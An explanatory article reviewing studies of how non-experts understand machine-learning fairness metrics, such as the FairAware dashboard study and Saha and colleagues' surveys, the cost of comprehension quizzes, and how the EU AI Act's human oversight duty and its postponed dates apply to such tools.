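Age could explain the link only if younger people also took longer, and the paper has no analysis that includes both age and time spent. To find out whether time itself helps, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a second session. Verheyden and colleagues recommend several short assessments instead of one long one, which is sensible but which they have not tested.

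The lack of a link between understanding and success is also uncertain, because the study could have missed a modest one. With 42 successful and 28 unsuccessful participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between the two groups' average test scores, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

### Naming the worst group without understanding the metric

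A user can name the worst-treated group by finding the lowest number or the reddest panel. Understanding the metrics matters when the user has to explain a result or choose between metrics. The table shows invented scores for two groups, and a higher score means a fairer result.

| | Women | Candidates aged 54 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 40 | 70 |
| Impact ratio | 50 | 70 |
| Consistency | 90 | 60 |
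| What-if fairness | 90 | 60 |
| Overall score, equal weights | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Overall score, first two metrics counted double | 60.0 | 66.7 |

With equal weights, older candidates have the lowest overall score. If the user doubles the weights of the first two metrics, women have the lowest score. Anyone can read these results, but to explain why they differ and decide which weights to use, the user needs to know that the first two metrics compare groups while the other two examine how the program treats individuals.

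The second and third tasks came closer to testing this, but setting weights has no right answer. The paper also doesn't report how many people identified a plausible cause in the third task. Only ten participants used the causal page for that task. Seven participants named the page as the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for the task it was built for.

In a harder test, participants could justify their weights, predict which group would become worst off after a change, or examine an attribute with no planted bias. The last task would show whether they can tell when nothing is wrong.

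Even specialists can confuse the direction of a metric. A low impact ratio is a warning sign of unfairness, but Verheyden and colleagues reverse this in an example of how a misunderstanding could mislead a group discussion. They describe people who think a high impact ratio means that an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite".

### Experiments on teaching fairness metrics

Low scores also occur outside FairAware. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) presented metrics to lay people as rules that a manager or teacher had to follow. One question was about demographic parity. If a teacher gives lollipops to 10 of the 100 children whose parents are artists, how many of the 200 other children must get one? The answer is 20, because both groups must receive lollipops at the same rate.

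In the first survey, 147 people correctly answered an average of 6.2 out of 9 questions (69%) about demographic parity. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would have got about 44% right.

The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules. The questions no longer fitted together well as a single test, so the researchers removed the worst ones separately for each rule. People averaged 53% on the remaining questions, compared with roughly 38% to 44% for guessing, depending on the rule. People who felt more confident about applying the rule scored higher in the first survey (a correlation of 0.39) but not in the second.

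People had the most trouble with the rule that required equal false negative rates, scoring 11 percentage points lower than with demographic parity. This rule is equal opportunity stated in terms of mistakes, and it requires that qualified women and men be equally likely to miss out on a job offer. Several participants couldn't see why a manager would reject qualified applicants. A designer could avoid some of this confusion by describing the rule as an equal chance of an offer for qualified people, although the survey did not test that wording.

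A wrong answer may also mean that someone wasn't applying the rule. Half of the participants in the second survey said they relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness. These participants were also worse at explaining the rule, so Saha and colleagues think they relied on their own ideas because they didn't understand the rule, not because they disliked it.

Better graphics help people remember a metric but may not help them understand it. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, taught disparate impact to 413 business students and analysed the results of the 382 who weren't studying computer science. (This is not the team that built Silva.) They randomly assigned students to text with simple images, a purpose-built static chart, or an interactive version of that chart.

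The students averaged 17% on the test before the lesson. When they answered the same questions afterward, those with either chart had improved by about 13 percentage points more than those with text. On new questions that required deeper understanding, accuracy was low and did not differ significantly among the three formats (p = .518). Only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive chart used its controls, so the experiment can't show how much the controls help people who use them.

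The results for reading time were similar to those in the FairAware study. Students with the static chart improved more on the repeated questions if they read for longer, but reading time had no significant effect on the deeper questions. The students could return to the material while answering, so they may have spent some of the extra time looking up answers. In both studies, the researchers measured reading time but did not assign it.

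### Comprehension checks and what they would cost

Verheyden and colleagues want fairness tools to include short, automatically marked quizzes. For example, a pop-up might ask whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance worsened. The tool could then explain whatever the user had misunderstood.

A single question of this kind would let many people pass by luck. Suppose 40 of 100 users know the answer and the other 60 guess among three options. About 20 of the guessers will be right, so a third of those who pass will have guessed. With two such questions, about 47 people will pass, about seven of them by guessing. Each extra question makes the check more reliable but takes more time, and participants already rated the mental demand of the FairAware session at 6.2 out of 7. In their comments, 22 of the 70 said they felt overwhelmed.

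Quizzes that a computer can easily mark also tend to be multiple-choice, and that format let people pass without being able to explain the impact ratio. Open questions avoid this problem, but someone has to mark them. A researcher could instead listen while people think aloud, as Luo and colleagues did in their credit study. But those sessions took almost two hours, and nine participants mentioned how much time and effort the metrics required.

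The more controversial proposal is to use test results to decide how much each person's opinion counts when a group sets a fairness policy. The argument for it is that someone who has misread a metric may push the group towards a policy they themselves don't want.

A quiz could, however, silence the people a policy affects most. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. People can also know that a rule would harm them without being able to calculate its result. On the other hand, Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule less tended to dislike it slightly less, so leaving misunderstandings uncorrected could also hide objections. This evidence is weak, because the correlation was only 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation.

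The quiz is better used to identify who needs more explanation, without giving anyone's opinion less weight. A stricter check makes sense for someone whose job is to approve the system. No experiment described here has tested whether such checks lead to better decisions.

### The EU's human oversight duty

Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has skimmed the dashboard does not provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand a system's capacities and limitations, to "correctly interpret" its output, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The low test scores matter here because a display that most users misread would be a poor way to enable correct interpretation. But the article does not require providers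 to test users' understanding, and the duty concerns the recommender itself, for which a fairness dashboard is one possible aid.

The Act's human oversight duty does not apply yet, although the paper says that the Act "now requires" it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI covered by certain product laws to 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must now support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

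The relevant date for a program like the one FairAware checks depends on who uses it. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a system that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to job seekers as high-risk, so the December 2027 date would apply. A similar tool that candidates run themselves, and that shares its suggestions only with them, falls outside this category.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that test whether oversight works but require much more expertise. A checklist could confirm that a company's staff had seen a fairness dashboard, but showing that they could interpret it would require something closer to the FairAware test, but with harder tasks and real decisions.
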